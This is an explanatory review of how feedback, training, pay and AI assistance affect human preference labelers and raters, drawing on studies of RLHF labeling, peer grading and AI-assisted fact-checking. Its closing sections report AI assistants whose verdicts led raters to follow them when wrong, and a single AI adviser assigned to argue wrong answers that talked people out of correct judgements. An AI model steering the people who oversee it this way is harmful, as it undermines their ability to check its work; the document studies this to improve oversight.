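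- **Task information:** Experts give correctness about twice as much weight as coherence, and take points off for unnecessary length.
- **Cognitive information:** You give length more than five times as much weight as correctness.
- **Functional validity information:** Your choices match the experts' 73% of the time.

The 1989 review identified task information as the part that seemed to improve performance. If this is also true of labeling, a project should spend more effort explaining the experts' priorities than analysing the labeler's. Bob's new weights are a form of task information, since they estimate what Alice values. A list of his suspect labels would be further from that kind of feedback.

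Labelers learn weights slowly from outcome feedback because one answer reveals little about them. When Bob learns that Alice preferred the shorter response in the example, he can conclude only that her weight for correctness is greater than her weight for complexity plus twice her weight for verbosity. Many priorities satisfy this condition, including some that reward length slightly. A labeler would need to see and remember many pairs to narrow them down. A sentence about the experts' priorities is much quicker to read, though it doesn't show the labeler how to recognise an incorrect answer.

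### Feedback that makes people worse

Telling people how they are doing can also lower their performance. The main evidence is *The effects of feedback interventions on performance* (Kluger and DeNisi, 1996), a meta-analysis of studies on many kinds of task. It combined 607 effects from 23,663 observations. According to CEBMa, an organisation that promotes evidence-based management, these came from 131 controlled studies with 12,652 participants.

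On average, feedback improved performance by 0.41 standard deviations. If performance follows a bell curve, the average person with feedback would do better than about 66% of people without it. But more than a third of the interventions lowered performance. Kluger and DeNisi found that neither chance nor whether the feedback was positive or negative could explain this. In a later summary, they report that information about failure and information about success had similar effects on average. Praising labelers for their correct answers could therefore still lower their performance.

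Kluger and DeNisi's explanation is that feedback shifts a person's attention to how to do the task, to how hard they are trying, or to themselves. The results in *The effects of feedback interventions on performance* suggest that feedback works less well as attention moves from the task to the self. "Check whether the advice solves the user's problem" keeps attention on the task, while "You are in the bottom 20% of labelers" draws it to the labeler's standing. A message about a labeler's own priorities could have either effect, depending on how the labeler takes it.

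This may be one reason why describing the expert's priorities seems to work better than describing the labeler's. The two bodies of research are consistent with each other, but neither shows that this holds for preference labels. Kluger and DeNisi also found that the effects of feedback depended on features of the task that researchers still understood poorly, so the average effect of 0.41 is a weak basis for predicting the effect on any particular labeling job.

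### Can people learn to judge by somebody else's rule?

Bob's update assumes that a person can keep their view of what is good but change how they turn it into a choice. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) tested this idea by having participants compare short clips of a vehicle moving around a grid. The vehicle lost a point for each move, gained one for each coin, and gained 50 for reaching the goal.

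There is more than one sensible way to judge such a clip. The partial return rule adds up the points earned during the clip. The regret rule measures how far the vehicle's decisions fell short of the best possible ones. Suppose two vehicles start from the same point. The first makes three moves away from the goal and collects two coins, while the second makes three moves towards the goal and collects none. They earn −1 and −3 points, so partial return favours the first. But the first is now six moves further from the goal. If both then drive straight there, it finishes four points behind, so regret favours the second.

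An algorithm that assumes people use one rule will learn the wrong thing if they use the other. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues therefore tried three ways of getting people to use a chosen rule: showing them the quantities it depends on, training them to follow it, and rewording the question. The first two brought people's judgements into close agreement with whichever rule the researchers chose. Rewording the question had significant effects only for some rules in some settings.

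These results support the simulation's most basic assumption, because people who knew what the points were worth learned to judge by a different standard. But the learning did not carry over reliably in a follow-up experiment, where participants had to learn a rule and then apply it to a different kind of task. Their choices did not conform to one of the rules. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suggest that the experiment may have been too tiring. A labeler who learns the right priorities on cooking questions may likewise fail to apply them to legal ones.

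Comparisons between language models' responses also usually concern a single response, unlike the series of decisions in the experiment. In that case, the rules that Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues studied give much the same result. The experiment shows that people can learn to combine known values, such as the number of coins, but labelers often have to work out the values first, such as how correct a response is.

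### Learning what a score means

Employers face a similar problem when managers rate staff or job candidates on qualities such as leadership and decisiveness. One manager may give any polite employee a 4 for interpersonal skill, while another reserves a 4 for someone who can calm an angry customer. Frame-of-reference training is meant to give managers a shared standard.

In a typical session, which may take about 45 minutes, the trainer defines each quality and describes behaviour that would earn a low, middling or high score. The trainees then watch a recorded performance and rate it. Finally, the trainer explains what score each quality should have received and why. Experienced raters usually set these target scores by agreement. Only the explanation is feedback on the trainees' own ratings, and the session combines it with instruction and practice.

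*Rater training revisited* (Roch, Woehr and colleagues, 2012), a meta-analysis with more than four times as many studies as the 1994 review it updated, found that frame-of-reference training improves rating accuracy. Of the approaches discussed here, this training has the broadest evidence that its benefits extend to judgements of complex performance. But the meta-analysis evaluated the training as a whole, so it doesn't show how much of the gain comes from the trainer's corrections. Some of it may come from clearer definitions or practice.

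*Frame of reference rater training issues* found that the training could improve accuracy even when people did the ratings two weeks later. Trainees also recalled more of the behaviour they had seen, but the quality of what they recalled didn't necessarily improve unless the researchers added training in how to observe. For a labeler, the equivalent might be practice in finding the claims in a response that need checking.

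Frame-of-reference training mostly teaches people what counts as good leadership, for example, rather than how much leadership should count towards an overall verdict. The simulation assumes that raters already share such standards, so Alice and Bob would give a response the same score for correctness. If real raters also shared them from the start, this kind of training would have little to improve.

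### Telling graders that they are too strict or too generous

The closest thing to a direct test of giving judges feedback on their own tendencies comes from an online university course on designing websites and apps. Kulkarni, Koh and colleagues (2013), in *Peer and Self Assessment in Massive Online Classes*, studied students in the course who graded each other's work. For each assignment, a student graded five submissions without knowing which one staff had also graded.

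The experiment involved 756 students who had completed the second assignment. One group saw a message above the grading sheet that told them whether their grading on the previous assignment had been "too high", "too low" or "just right". The message was based on a submission that staff had also graded, and "just right" meant the student's grade was within 10% of the staff's. The other group saw no message.

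The researchers then repeatedly drew peer grades at random and compared their median with the staff grade. The average error was 6.77% with feedback and 7.74% without it. The difference of 0.97 percentage points is statistically significant and is about an eighth of the error without feedback. On an assignment marked out of 35, it is a third of a point, less than the smallest step on the grading scale. Of the students who commented on the feedback, 55 welcomed it and none complained.

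The message improved accuracy only slightly, but both groups had already been trained. Before each assignment, every student practised on submissions that staff had graded and saw the staff's grade with an explanation. Students moved on once their grades were close to the staff's, or after five attempts. There may also have been little room left for improvement. When Kulkarni and colleagues later had three staff members grade each of 50 submissions, a staff grade typically differed from the staff average by 6.7%. That is about as large as the students' error, although the two are measured differently.

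The same disagreements make the messages unreliable for individual students. Each message was based on one staff member's grade for one submission. A usually accurate student who graded that submission too generously, or was compared with an unusually strict staff member, would read that they graded "too high" and might then become too harsh. Basing the message on several submissions would reduce this risk, but staff would have to grade more work.

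Some of the gain may have come from effort rather than learning. The messages reminded students that somebody was checking their grades against the staff's, and students who saw a blank space instead got no such reminder. The experiment did not test whether the gain lasted after the messages stopped. Students' agreement with staff generally improved over the course anyway. The share of median grades within 5% of the staff's rose from 26.4% on the first assignment to 43.9% on the fourth, then fell to 36.8% on the fifth.

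"Too high" is also simpler feedback than a labeler would need for comparisons. A grader can respond by taking a few points off every score, without changing what they value. Lowering two responses' scores by the same amount doesn't change which one is preferred. The closest equivalent for a preference label would be a message such as "You choose the longer response too often", and to act on it, the labeler would have to treat some responses differently from others.

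The course provides an example of a bias that a general message would miss. Students graded work from their own country 3.6% higher on average, even though they didn't see the names of the people they graded. They may have understood local ideas better, or recognised and favoured work from home. Telling a student who is generous only towards such work to grade everything lower would make their other grades worse, so they need to know when the problem occurs.

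### Does the labeler need to learn the weights?

The human studies provide some evidence that people can change how they judge when someone explains the standard, but little evidence that labelers perceive each quality as experts do or will apply a new standard fully and consistently. The simulation therefore focuses on the part of the problem that may be easiest to solve in other ways.

If labelers score each quality separately, a project's developers can weight the scores themselves. HelpSteer2's developers chose the weights after annotators had scored the four qualities. Bob's mistaken priorities would do no harm in such a project, because nobody would ask him which response was better overall. He would give each response in the first example the same four scores as Alice would, and a program would apply her weights and pick the shorter one. The program's choice would match hers every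 time, compared with 89% of the time after Bob's update.

The simulated update depends on these scores too, since the support vector machine learns from the differences between them. A project that collected only overall choices would have to get scores for the responses before it could calculate what to tell Bob, and it might as well then use those scores directly.

Separate scores take more work, since labelers make eight judgements per pair instead of one, and the project still needs a rule for anything a weighted sum can't express. If a project can only collect one overall choice per pair, explaining the experts' priorities to labelers is still worth trying. When labelers give separate scores, feedback could focus on the scores themselves, as frame-of-reference training does.

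Kulkarni and colleagues had some success with rewriting the grading criteria instead of giving graders feedback. Between two runs of the course, they replaced vague words such as "interesting" and split questions such as "Is the prototype complete and functional?" into two. Grading error fell from 12.4% to 9.9%. The two runs had different students, so differences between the classes may explain some of the drop. But the drop was about two and a half times as large as the one from telling students about their bias, and every later grader could use the clearer questions without individual feedback.

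## What feedback do labelers get in working projects?

Annotation projects that give labelers feedback tend to combine it with training, selection, pay incentives and the threat of dismissal, so it is much easier to find out what a project does than whether the feedback helps.

### A closely managed project

OpenAI's summarization project is a well-documented case of feedback on preference labels. In an earlier project, labelers' judgements had not matched the researchers'. To avoid repeating this, Stiennon and colleagues sent out comparisons in large batches and stayed in close contact with the labelers.

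The researchers first compared many summaries themselves, hired a few labelers, and discussed disagreements. They then drafted instructions for a larger group. New labelers, who came from the freelancing site Upwork and two labeling companies, went through paid training on a shared set of comparisons. For some comparisons, they immediately saw which summary the researchers had chosen and why. The researchers kept the labelers who worked fast enough and agreed with them often enough.

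After training, the feedback became less direct. Other labelers also judged between 10% and 20% of each labeler's comparisons, so the researchers could show labelers where they had disagreed. Seeing a disagreement may prompt a labeler to look again, but it doesn't reveal which choice the researchers would have made. Labelers could also ask questions in a shared chat room, attend office hours and occasionally discuss disagreements with a researcher on a video call.

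The project relied on feedback to teach labelers how to weigh the qualities of a good summary. Its instructions listed six qualities, roughly in order of importance, but gave no fixed rules for trading one off against another. They described making these trade-offs as "something you'll pick up through practice and feedback on our website". Labelers therefore had to infer part of the researchers' standard from individual cases.

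Stiennon and colleagues credit their procedure with the high agreement between labelers and researchers. But as part of that procedure, they also removed people who did badly in training and, later, the lowest performers, and they paid by the hour, so nobody earned more by rushing. Any of these measures could have raised agreement even if labelers learned nothing from feedback.

The researchers also checked whether labelers' standards shifted over time. Most batches included comparisons between an early model's summaries and those by the people who wrote the posts, and the share of labelers preferring each kind stayed roughly constant. This suggests that the group's taste was stable, but it is a weak test of learning, because a labeler who corrected as many mistakes in favour of the model as against it would become more accurate without changing that share.

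### How often do researchers report feedback?

*Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild* (Klie, Eckart de Castilho and Gurevych, 2023) examined 591 papers that introduced text datasets, of which 314 reported that people had labeled or checked the data. The papers rarely mentioned training annotators, running a pilot study or working in rounds with improvements in between. Many also did not properly report who the annotators were or how the project managed quality. Klie and colleagues rated quality management as good or excellent in most projects but subpar in 30%.

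Labelers may have received feedback even if a paper doesn't mention it. Authors have limited space and may consider staff training too routine to include. If they bought the labels from a supplier, they may not know what its managers told the labelers. Because the survey covers published datasets, it reveals little about preference data that AI companies keep private. When a paper mentions "training", the labelers may only have read instructions and practised, without seeing corrections of their own work.

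Klie and colleagues recommend a process that allows for feedback. Annotators label a batch, the project evaluates it, and if the quality is too low, the project retrains the annotators, clarifies the guidelines or sends the batch back for correction. Klie and colleagues base this recommendation on textbooks and common practice, and note that few studies have thoroughly measured how such methods affect quality.

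They also want labeling to be stable, so that similar items get similar labels early and late in a project, and they name learning through practice as one cause of instability. Effective feedback would cause the same instability. If labelers stop favouring long answers halfway through, the first half of the dataset still contains the old bias, and the project would have to relabel the early batches or give them less weight.

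### Direct contact or an intermediary

*A Longitudinal Study on Different Annotator Feedback Loops in Complex RAG Tasks* (Rosenthal, Hanafi et al., 2025) compared two ways of getting feedback from IBM researchers to annotators. It followed two groups of annotators from May 2024 to May 2025. The seven internal annotators also worked at IBM and could reach the researchers by instant message, email or video call. The 40 external annotators worked through an annotation company. The researchers met the company's representative weekly and gave their feedback in batches, and the representative decided how to pass it on.

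The annotators wrote test conversations for chatbots that look up documents before answering, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). They asked a question, checked the passages the system found, searched for better ones and corrected the answer. This is harder than choosing between two responses, and it produces text rather than preference labels.

In a pilot, both groups wrote conversations that were too easy for the chatbot. The researchers asked for questions that drew on more varied passages and produced answers that needed correction. They gave both groups revised slides and examples, and added hints and a checklist to the software. The internal group also had video meetings and a second small pilot with real-time feedback.

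| Average per conversation | External, pilot | Internal, pilot | External, main task | Internal, main task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turns (one question and answer) | 4.0 | 3.7 | 4.2 | 7.6 |
| Answers the annotator edited | 1.1 | 1.5 | 3.0 | 7.0 |
| Different relevant passages | 4.5 | 4.0 | 7.3 | 17.1 |

The groups started close together and ended far apart, which is better evidence than a single comparison at the end would be. But much of the gap is due to the internal group's longer conversations. The share of answers that annotators edited rose from about 28% to 71% in the external group and from about 41% to 92% in the internal group, so both groups improved by similar amounts on this measure. The number of different passages per turn rose from about 1.1 in both groups during the pilot to 1.7 in the external group and 2.3 in the internal group.

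The external figures for the main task leave out the weakest work, since the annotation company had already rejected 309 of its annotators' 800 conversations. Internal annotators then accepted 87% of the internal conversations they reviewed and 69% of the external ones. If the external conversations they reviewed were typical of those the company had kept, only about 42% of the original 800 would have passed both checks. The internal annotators also accepted 72% of a set of conversations that a language model had generated.

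The reviewers were comparing their own group's work with that of strangers, and Rosenthal and colleagues acknowledge that the reviewers may have favoured their own group. The researchers checked the reviewers' decisions against automatic warnings about problems such as too few edits. At least one warning appeared on 74% of the external conversations that the reviewers rejected and on 60% of those they accepted, so the warnings do little to rule out favouritism. A blind review by people from neither group would have been a better test.

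Rosenthal and colleagues conclude that closer contact improves quality but reduces quantity and diversity. The external group wrote about 5,000 conversations and the internal group about 1,500, but the external group had almost six times as many people. Each internal annotator wrote more on average (about 214 conversations against 125), though we don't know how many hours either group worked. The internal group may have written less simply because it was smaller. The researchers also say the external group's questions were more varied, but the internal group scored higher on the measure they report, the number of different passages in a conversation.

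Besides getting different feedback, the two groups differed in experience and pay. Most internal annotators had at least five years' experience, while most of the external annotators who answered a survey had less than three. Internal annotators earned an hourly wage, but external annotators earned money only for accepted conversations. The difference in pay may have mattered little in the pilot, when conversations were short and easy. Once the researchers asked for harder ones, external annotators earned nothing more for the extra time they spent searching. The survey responses fit this explanation, since internal annotators typically reported spending 60 to 75 minutes on a conversation and external annotators 30 to 45. We therefore can't tell from the study how much of the gap came from feedback.

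Contact with the internal group also improved the instructions for everyone. Internal annotators described their difficulties directly to the researchers, who found the same problems in the external group's work and revised the guidelines and video tutorials. The external annotators had no direct contact with the researchers, who never heard from them about the quality of the tutorials. Rosenthal and colleagues suggest building feedback into the software when direct contact is impossible. This is sensible, but external annotators rated the automatic hints as less important to quality than internal ones did (2.9 against 4.3 out of 5).

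### Paying for effort that nobody can see

A different account of why labels go wrong treats the labeler's effort as the main problem, and pay is central to it. A company can see which response a labeler chose, but not whether the labeler read both. Economists call this a principal-agent problem, in which a principal pays an agent for work whose quality the principal can't observe directly. *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) treats the company as the principal and the labeler as the agent.

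In the paper's model, a labeler judges a share $\eta$ of the items carefully and flips a coin on the rest. More care takes more effort, so the labeler chooses $\eta$ by weighing that effort against the expected pay. The company can't observe $\eta$, so it checks some items and bases pay on how many pass. Each item passes with probability

$$\frac{1 + c\,\eta}{2}$$

Here $c$ is a number from 0 to 1 that measures how much the check reveals. If $c$ is 0, a careful labeler passes half the time, like someone flipping coins. If $c$ is 1, a fully careful labeler always passes.

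When labelers are checked against an expert's choices, $c$ depends on how clear the choices are. Suppose that on every pair, 95% of careful labelers and 95% of experts would choose the same response. Then $c$ is 4 × 0.45 × 0.45 = 0.81. A fully careful labeler agrees with the expert 90.5% of the time, and one who is careful on only 80% of items agrees 82.4% of the time. Fewer than 100 checked items are enough to make that difference twice its standard error.

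If the split is 60 to 40 instead, $c$ falls to 0.04 and the two labelers agree with the expert 52% and 51.6% of the time. Telling them apart with the same confidence would take more than 60,000 items. This makes preferences harder to monitor than facts. A careful person may well disagree with the expert on a close preference, whereas a wrong label on a factual question with a settled answer is evidence of a mistake.

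Real datasets fall between these extremes. Liu, Wang and colleagues estimate that even an ideal test, which uses the true share of people who prefer each response, would need 100 to 500 items per labeler on three public preference datasets, and far fewer on a fourth, where most choices are clear. They point out that a company that can pay experts to check several hundred labels per person each week could have the experts do the labeling instead.

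The company can't judge labelers by the finished model either. The model is trained on labels from many people, and often some from AI, so a poor result doesn't show whose labels caused it.

### Repeated items and gold items

One way to avoid expert checks is to give labelers some items twice and see whether they make the same choice. Liu, Wang and colleagues calculate that this usually needs fewer checked items than comparison with an expert, especially on close pairs. This advantage depends on assuming that careful labelers rarely change their minds, however close the pair. In one set of simulations, a careful labeler repeats the same choice 99% of the time. Real people may change their minds most often on close pairs, where this check is supposed to have the greatest advantage.

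Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, use gold items instead. They argue that a gold item should have a clear answer, so that a wrong choice indicates carelessness, and should look like an ordinary item, so that labelers don't take special care with it. As candidates, they choose the pairs on which a reward model is most confident, and they suggest that human experts then filter the list. On most of the six preference datasets they tried, when they took the 10% of pairs on which the reward model was most confident, it matched the human label on more than 90% of them.

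They tested these items with 90 annotators on Prolific. Some annotators got realistic gold items, and others got obvious attention checks such as "Please select the first option". Realistic items produced a larger accuracy gap on the remaining questions between people who passed every check and people who failed at least one, so the realistic items were better at identifying good annotators. The paper also takes the larger gap as a sign that realistic items influenced behaviour more, but a test that is better at identifying good annotators would produce a larger gap even if nobody worked differently.

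Both papers also cover how to base pay on the checks. A company can pay a bonus to every labeler above a threshold, or pay in proportion to the share of checks passed. Under a bonus scheme, a labeler who expects to pass comfortably can work less and still expect the bonus. *How Humans Help LLMs* compares each scheme with an ideal in which the company can see effort directly. Checking four times as many items cuts the company's loss relative to this ideal to about a quarter of its original size with proportional pay, but only to a little under half with a bonus.

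These results assume that labelers dislike uncertain pay and that the company has to compensate them for it. If labelers cared only about their average pay, the number of checks wouldn't matter in this model. The IBM study's external annotators worked under something close to a bonus scheme, since improving a conversation beyond the passing standard didn't raise their pay.

### Too little effort or too little knowledge?

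Liu, Wang and colleagues recognise that poor labels can come from lack of expertise as well as tiredness or carelessness. But their model includes only careful labels and coin flips, so it can't represent a labeler who tries hard and is consistently wrong.

The simulated labeler Bob, who overvalued long answers, is such a case. He applied his own priorities to every pair and matched the expert's choice about 73% of the time. If $c$ were 0.81, the model's estimate would be that he was careful on only 57% of the pairs and chose at random on the rest. A company that trusted this estimate would offer him a bonus for trying harder, but he needed to learn that experts value correctness over length.

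Repeated items would lead to the opposite mistake. Bob would choose the longer answer both times, pass every check and earn the maximum under proportional pay. A consistency check can't detect a bias that a labeler applies every time.

Using both checks would help a company decide who needs teaching:

| Repeats own choices | Agrees with experts on clear items | Likely explanation | Possible response |
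|---|---|---|---|
| Usually | Usually | Careful, with a similar standard | None needed |
| Usually | Often not | Mistaken belief or different priorities | Explain the standard |
| Often not | Often not | Carelessness or honest guessing | Find out which before changing pay |

Honest guessing is easy to mistake for laziness. A labeler who must choose between two drug doses and can't look them up may guess differently each time, just like someone who hasn't read the question. A bonus for accuracy could help tell the two apart, because a careless labeler should improve quickly, while one who lacks the knowledge can improve only by finding the answer, which takes time and a reliable source.

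The IBM survey suggests that practice alone may not correct a misunderstanding. Annotators were supposed to decide which passages were relevant before editing the chatbot's answer. All seven internal annotators described the steps in the right order, but three of the ten external annotators who had each written more than 100 conversations did not. Although these three were paid only for accepted work, they may never have been told about the mistake.

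Gold items that are good for setting pay are often poor for teaching. Items used to set pay should be so clear that anyone who reads them gets them right, while teaching items have to cover mistakes that careful people make. Choosing gold items by a reward model's confidence could even reinforce such mistakes. For example, a model that has learned to favour long answers may be most confident when one answer is much longer than the other, and a labeler who correctly prefers the shorter one would lose the bonus. Items used to set pay also work best when labelers can't recognise them, but teaching requires showing the answers. A project that does both will probably need two separate sets of items.

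## Does AI assistance or AI-written feedback bring labelers closer to experts?

AI assistance can bring labelers' judgements closer to experts' on the item they are judging, but only some kinds do, and the gains may disappear as labelers get better at the task. The evidence on AI-written feedback is more limited. A large trial found that it led conference reviewers to revise their reviews, but did not show that it made their verdicts more accurate.

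Assistance and feedback can contain the same words, but labelers read assistance before choosing a label and feedback afterward. Labelers can apply what they learn from feedback to later items, whereas a project has to provide assistance again for each one. Wrong feedback may therefore affect more labels than wrong assistance, since labelers may repeat the error on every similar item that follows.

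Early work on assistance focused on critiques. In 2022, Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI proposed self-critique, in which a model points out flaws in its own output to help the person evaluating it. OpenAI's CriticGPT (2024) looked for bugs in language models' output. Jain and colleagues describe its results as mixed, because CriticGPT did better than individual people, but people working with it did no better than CriticGPT alone. It also faced a trade-off between finding more real problems and inventing fewer.

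### What should an assistant show?

In Jain and colleagues' fact-checking study, the same AI, a version of Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, served as both rater and assistant. It split each sentence into separate claims, searched the web, picked out relevant quotes, explained what they implied for each claim, and gave a verdict of "accurate" or "inaccurate". The researchers ran it 50 times on each sentence and discarded badly formatted runs. They used the most common verdict as the AI's rating and the share of the remaining runs that agreed with it as the AI's confidence.

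The 280 sentences sent to people were those where the AI's confidence was 62% or lower. The researchers chose this cut-off because it worked well on these same sentences, so the gain from combining AI and human ratings (from 87.7% to 89.3%) might be slightly smaller on new ones.

They then recruited ten separate groups of Prolific raters, averaging 72 people each. One group worked unassisted, and the other nine saw different parts of the AI's output. The "debate" group saw two AI-written arguments, one that the sentence was accurate and one that it was inaccurate. The table gives the average accuracy of individual raters on the 280 sentences for five of the groups.

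| What raters saw | All 280 sentences | AI's verdict right | AI's verdict wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistance | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results | 68.7% | No clear change | No clear change |
| Search results and selected quotes | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Search results, quotes, reasoning and verdicts | 69.8% | 86% | About 45% |
| Debate | 64.9% | No clear change | No clear change |

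The 45% is estimated from the other figures in its row and the AI's 60.5% accuracy on these sentences. Its column shows over-reliance on the AI. Raters who saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts did much better than unassisted raters when the AI was right, and much worse when it was wrong. Raters who saw only search results and quotes gained less when the AI was right, but did no worse than unassisted raters when it was wrong.

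Showing search results and quotes was the only form of assistance that raised overall accuracy significantly (p = 0.023). But the researchers compared nine forms of assistance with the same unassisted group, and if none of them had any effect, at least one would still produce a result this strong roughly one time in five. Search results and quotes did significantly better than debate and than a verdict with a confidence score, but not significantly better than the full output with reasoning and verdicts. The evidence that verdicts caused over-reliance is much stronger (p < 0.001 when raters also saw the reasoning).

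### Why did verdicts mislead people?

The warnings given to raters didn't prevent over-reliance. Their instructions said that the assistant was still learning and could make mistakes, a notice above each output told them to be careful, and the AI's verdicts carried the words "could be incorrect".

One likely reason is that a verdict with reasoning gives raters a complete answer they can accept without checking, while quotes leave them to decide for themselves. Quotes can also help when the AI's verdict is wrong, since the AI may have found the right web page but misread it. The software checked that each quote appeared word for word in the search results, so the assistant couldn't show raters an invented quote, although the source could still be unreliable.

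Jain and colleagues suggest this explanation but did not test it directly. They sorted sentences by whether the AI's final verdict was right, without assessing the quotes separately. A stronger test would compare good and bad quotes among sentences where the verdict was wrong.

Choosing sentences on which the AI had low confidence also made its verdicts unusually harmful, because people saw them only where the AI was often wrong. Compared with no assistance, the full output added about 15 percentage points when the AI was right and subtracted about 16 when it was wrong. Quotes added 8 points when the AI was right and 2.5 when it was wrong. If these effects held on other sentences, the full output would help more than the quotes once the AI was right about 74% of the time. But this would be of little use to a project, because the AI does better than people on sentences where its confidence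 is high, and the project could just accept its verdicts there.

The form of assistance also affects how much majority voting can help, since voting can't correct a mistake when most raters copy the same wrong verdict. In a follow-up that gave raters search results and quotes, individual raters were right on 75.1% of the 280 sentences and the majority was right on 84.5%, so many of their mistakes must have differed.

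Debate avoided over-reliance, but it didn't help raters when the AI's usual verdict was right. The two arguments together were twice as long as any other display, and raters may have ignored them. The model also hadn't been trained to argue both sides.

### Does paying for accuracy help?

Carelessness could explain both the low unassisted scores and the over-reliance, so the researchers repeated three of the conditions with new raters and offered them a bonus equal to their hourly pay for getting at least 80% of their ratings right.

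The bonus did not significantly raise overall accuracy on the 280 sentences. Unassisted raters scored 68.9% with it and 67.3% without it, and raters who saw quotes scored 72.4% with it and 73.3% without it. Raters who saw reasoning and verdicts still followed the AI when it was wrong. The bonus made people slower, so they seem to have put in more effort without becoming much more accurate.

This suggests that many mistakes came from a lack of knowledge or good sources rather than a lack of effort. But the 80% target may have been too high to motivate people, since a rater who is right 70% of the time has only about a one-in-nine chance of reaching it over 36 sentences. Effort may also have mattered on the sentences the AI got wrong, where unassisted accuracy was 67.1% with the bonus and 61.4% without it, although the difference was only just significant (p = 0.049).

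### Raters who improved without feedback

The study's best result, a combined accuracy of 91.3%, came from giving the 280 sentences to people who saw search results and quotes. This was two points higher than with unassisted people, but the unassisted ratings came from the first wave of the study, while the assisted ratings came from a later wave open to everyone who had already taken part. Jain and colleagues acknowledge that practice may have contributed to the gain.

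The final wave gives a fairer comparison because assisted and unassisted raters worked during the same period. Combined accuracy was 90.3% without assistance and 90.5% with search results and quotes. About half of the two-point gain therefore appeared without assistance, even though this wave had fewer votes per sentence.

By then, unassisted raters' average accuracy across all 1,918 sentences had risen to 82.7%, from 75.1% in the first wave. Search results and quotes no longer made a significant difference. The full output with a confidence score now lowered accuracy on the 280 sentences from 74.1% to 70.0% (p = 0.004).

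This reversal makes sense if practised raters could find good sources themselves. Copying the AI would also have lowered their accuracy more than that of less practised raters. Someone who accepted every AI verdict on these sentences would score 60.5%, about 7 points below the unassisted raters in the ten-group experiment and about 14 points below those in the final wave. Feedback that works could have the same effect as practice, so a project that trains its labelers should test its AI assistance again afterwards.

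The 7.6-point rise doesn't seem to have come from feedback on the ratings. Before they started, raters took a short comprehension quiz with immediate feedback and had to get every question right to continue. The study describes no such feedback on their sentence ratings. At most, raters in the bonus groups could have worked out from their pay whether they had reached 80%.

Several other things could explain the rise. Raters had practised on this task, and some had worked on other Google teams' fact-checking tasks, which may have included corrections. Some had also used the assistant in earlier waves. Seeing which searches it ran and which quotes it chose may have taught them how to check a claim, much as reading an expert's solution helped the web searchers in Doroudi and colleagues' experiment. The final wave didn't separate people who had seen the assistant from those who hadn't.

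The mix of raters may also have changed. Suppose half of the original raters were right 85% of the time and half 65%, which gives the first-wave average of 75%. If the stronger raters were more likely to return, the average would rise without anyone learning. Nearly nine in ten of the returning raters would have to come from the stronger half for this alone to raise the average to 82.7%. That seems unlikely, but a smaller shift could explain part of the rise.

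It's also unclear how much the group's combined judgement improved. The study gives the first wave's majority-vote accuracy as 80.6% in one place and 84.7% in another, and the final wave's as 85.8%. If the higher figure is right, majority voting was already correcting most of the mistakes that individual raters later learned to avoid.

If this project had introduced feedback between the two waves, all 7.6 points would have looked like an effect of the feedback in a before-and-after comparison. That is several times the gain from visible gold in the face-labelling experiment, or from telling students that their grades were too high or too low, although the scales differ. Researchers should include a control group that does the same amount of labeling over the same period, assign people to groups at random, and track who leaves each group, because feedback may affect who comes back.

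### When research makes people more confident in a wrong answer

Fact-checkers can often settle a question with a good web page, but specialist questions are harder to check. In *Confirmation Bias* (2026), Recchia, Mangat and colleagues gave 106 freelancers 48 two-choice questions about surgery, contract law, the law of evidence and translation from Lojban, an invented language. Participants gave their initial view, saw GPT-4's answer, and then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online. They knew that GPT-4 was usually but not always right.

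Half of the participants also saw six questions, written by GPT-4, to help them check its answer. These did not improve accuracy, which was 73% with the questions and 74% without them. GPT-4 alone was right 75% of the time, so accepting all its answers would have worked just as well as the roughly 16 hours of research each participant did.

After their research, participants were more confident in GPT-4's answer than before, even when it was wrong. Some said they concluded the AI must be right because they had found nothing to contradict it. Finding no contradiction is weak evidence if the person doesn't know where to look for one. Experts who reviewed the 12 questions GPT-4 got wrong thought only 39% of its suggested questions were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer.

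Recchia and colleagues attribute the growing confidence to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour information that supports what one already believes. The results fit this explanation, but every participant saw GPT-4's answer before doing research. Without a comparison group that researched the questions first, we can't tell how much of the misplaced confidence came from seeing the answer rather than from misleading sources or difficult subjects. Participants did become less confident in wrong answers than in right ones, so their checking was of some use.

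Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed the conversations from Bowman and colleagues' sandwiching experiment, in which people with a chatbot did better than people alone or the chatbot alone. On the factual questions, people who ended up with the right answer had sent the chatbot fewer messages (4.5 on average, compared with 5.6), and accuracy was highest when they sent none. Recchia and colleagues suggest a less encouraging explanation for the experiment's result, that participants may simply have answered the questions they knew and accepted the chatbot's answer to the rest.

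This strategy can beat both the person and the model without anyone checking the model's work. Suppose a person knows the answers to 30% of a set of four-option questions and guesses the rest, for a score of 47.5%. The model gets 70% right, whether or not the person knows the answer. If the person answers the questions they know and defers on the others, the pair scores

$$0.3 + 0.7 \times 0.7 = 0.79$$

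But if the model also correctly answers every question the person can, the pair scores 70%, the same as the model alone. The benefit disappears as the model learns what the person knows, which is the situation scalable oversight is supposed to prepare for.

The message counts are only indirect evidence, since people probably ask more about hard questions. In the experiment's other task, about long stories that participants didn't have time to read, the number of messages wasn't significantly related to accuracy. Deferring only when unsure would have helped little there, because participants knew almost none of the answers.

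### Hearing both sides

Arguments on both sides might help people resist an assistant that is wrong. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), Rahman, Issaka and colleagues tested this with 121 claims about COVID-19, which experts had checked against scientific articles. Half of the 68 participants accepted the scientific consensus and half were sceptical of it. Participants judged a claim before and after discussing it with one or two AI advisers over three rounds.

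People's accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% when two GPT-4o advisers argued opposite sides, but fell slightly, from 61.4% to 60.0%, with a single adviser. After the discussion, people who accepted the consensus were 71.1% accurate with debate and 55.9% accurate with one adviser. The gap was smaller for sceptical people, at 69.0% and 64.3%, and could be due to chance (p = 0.2).

However, the researchers told the single adviser which side to argue at random, so it was wrong about half the time. When it argued for the wrong answer, people who had started with the right one kept it only 49% of the time. This is strong evidence that a persuasive AI can talk people out of correct judgements, but it doesn't show that debate is better than an assistant that gives its own best answer, as GPT-4 did in the freelancers' experiment.

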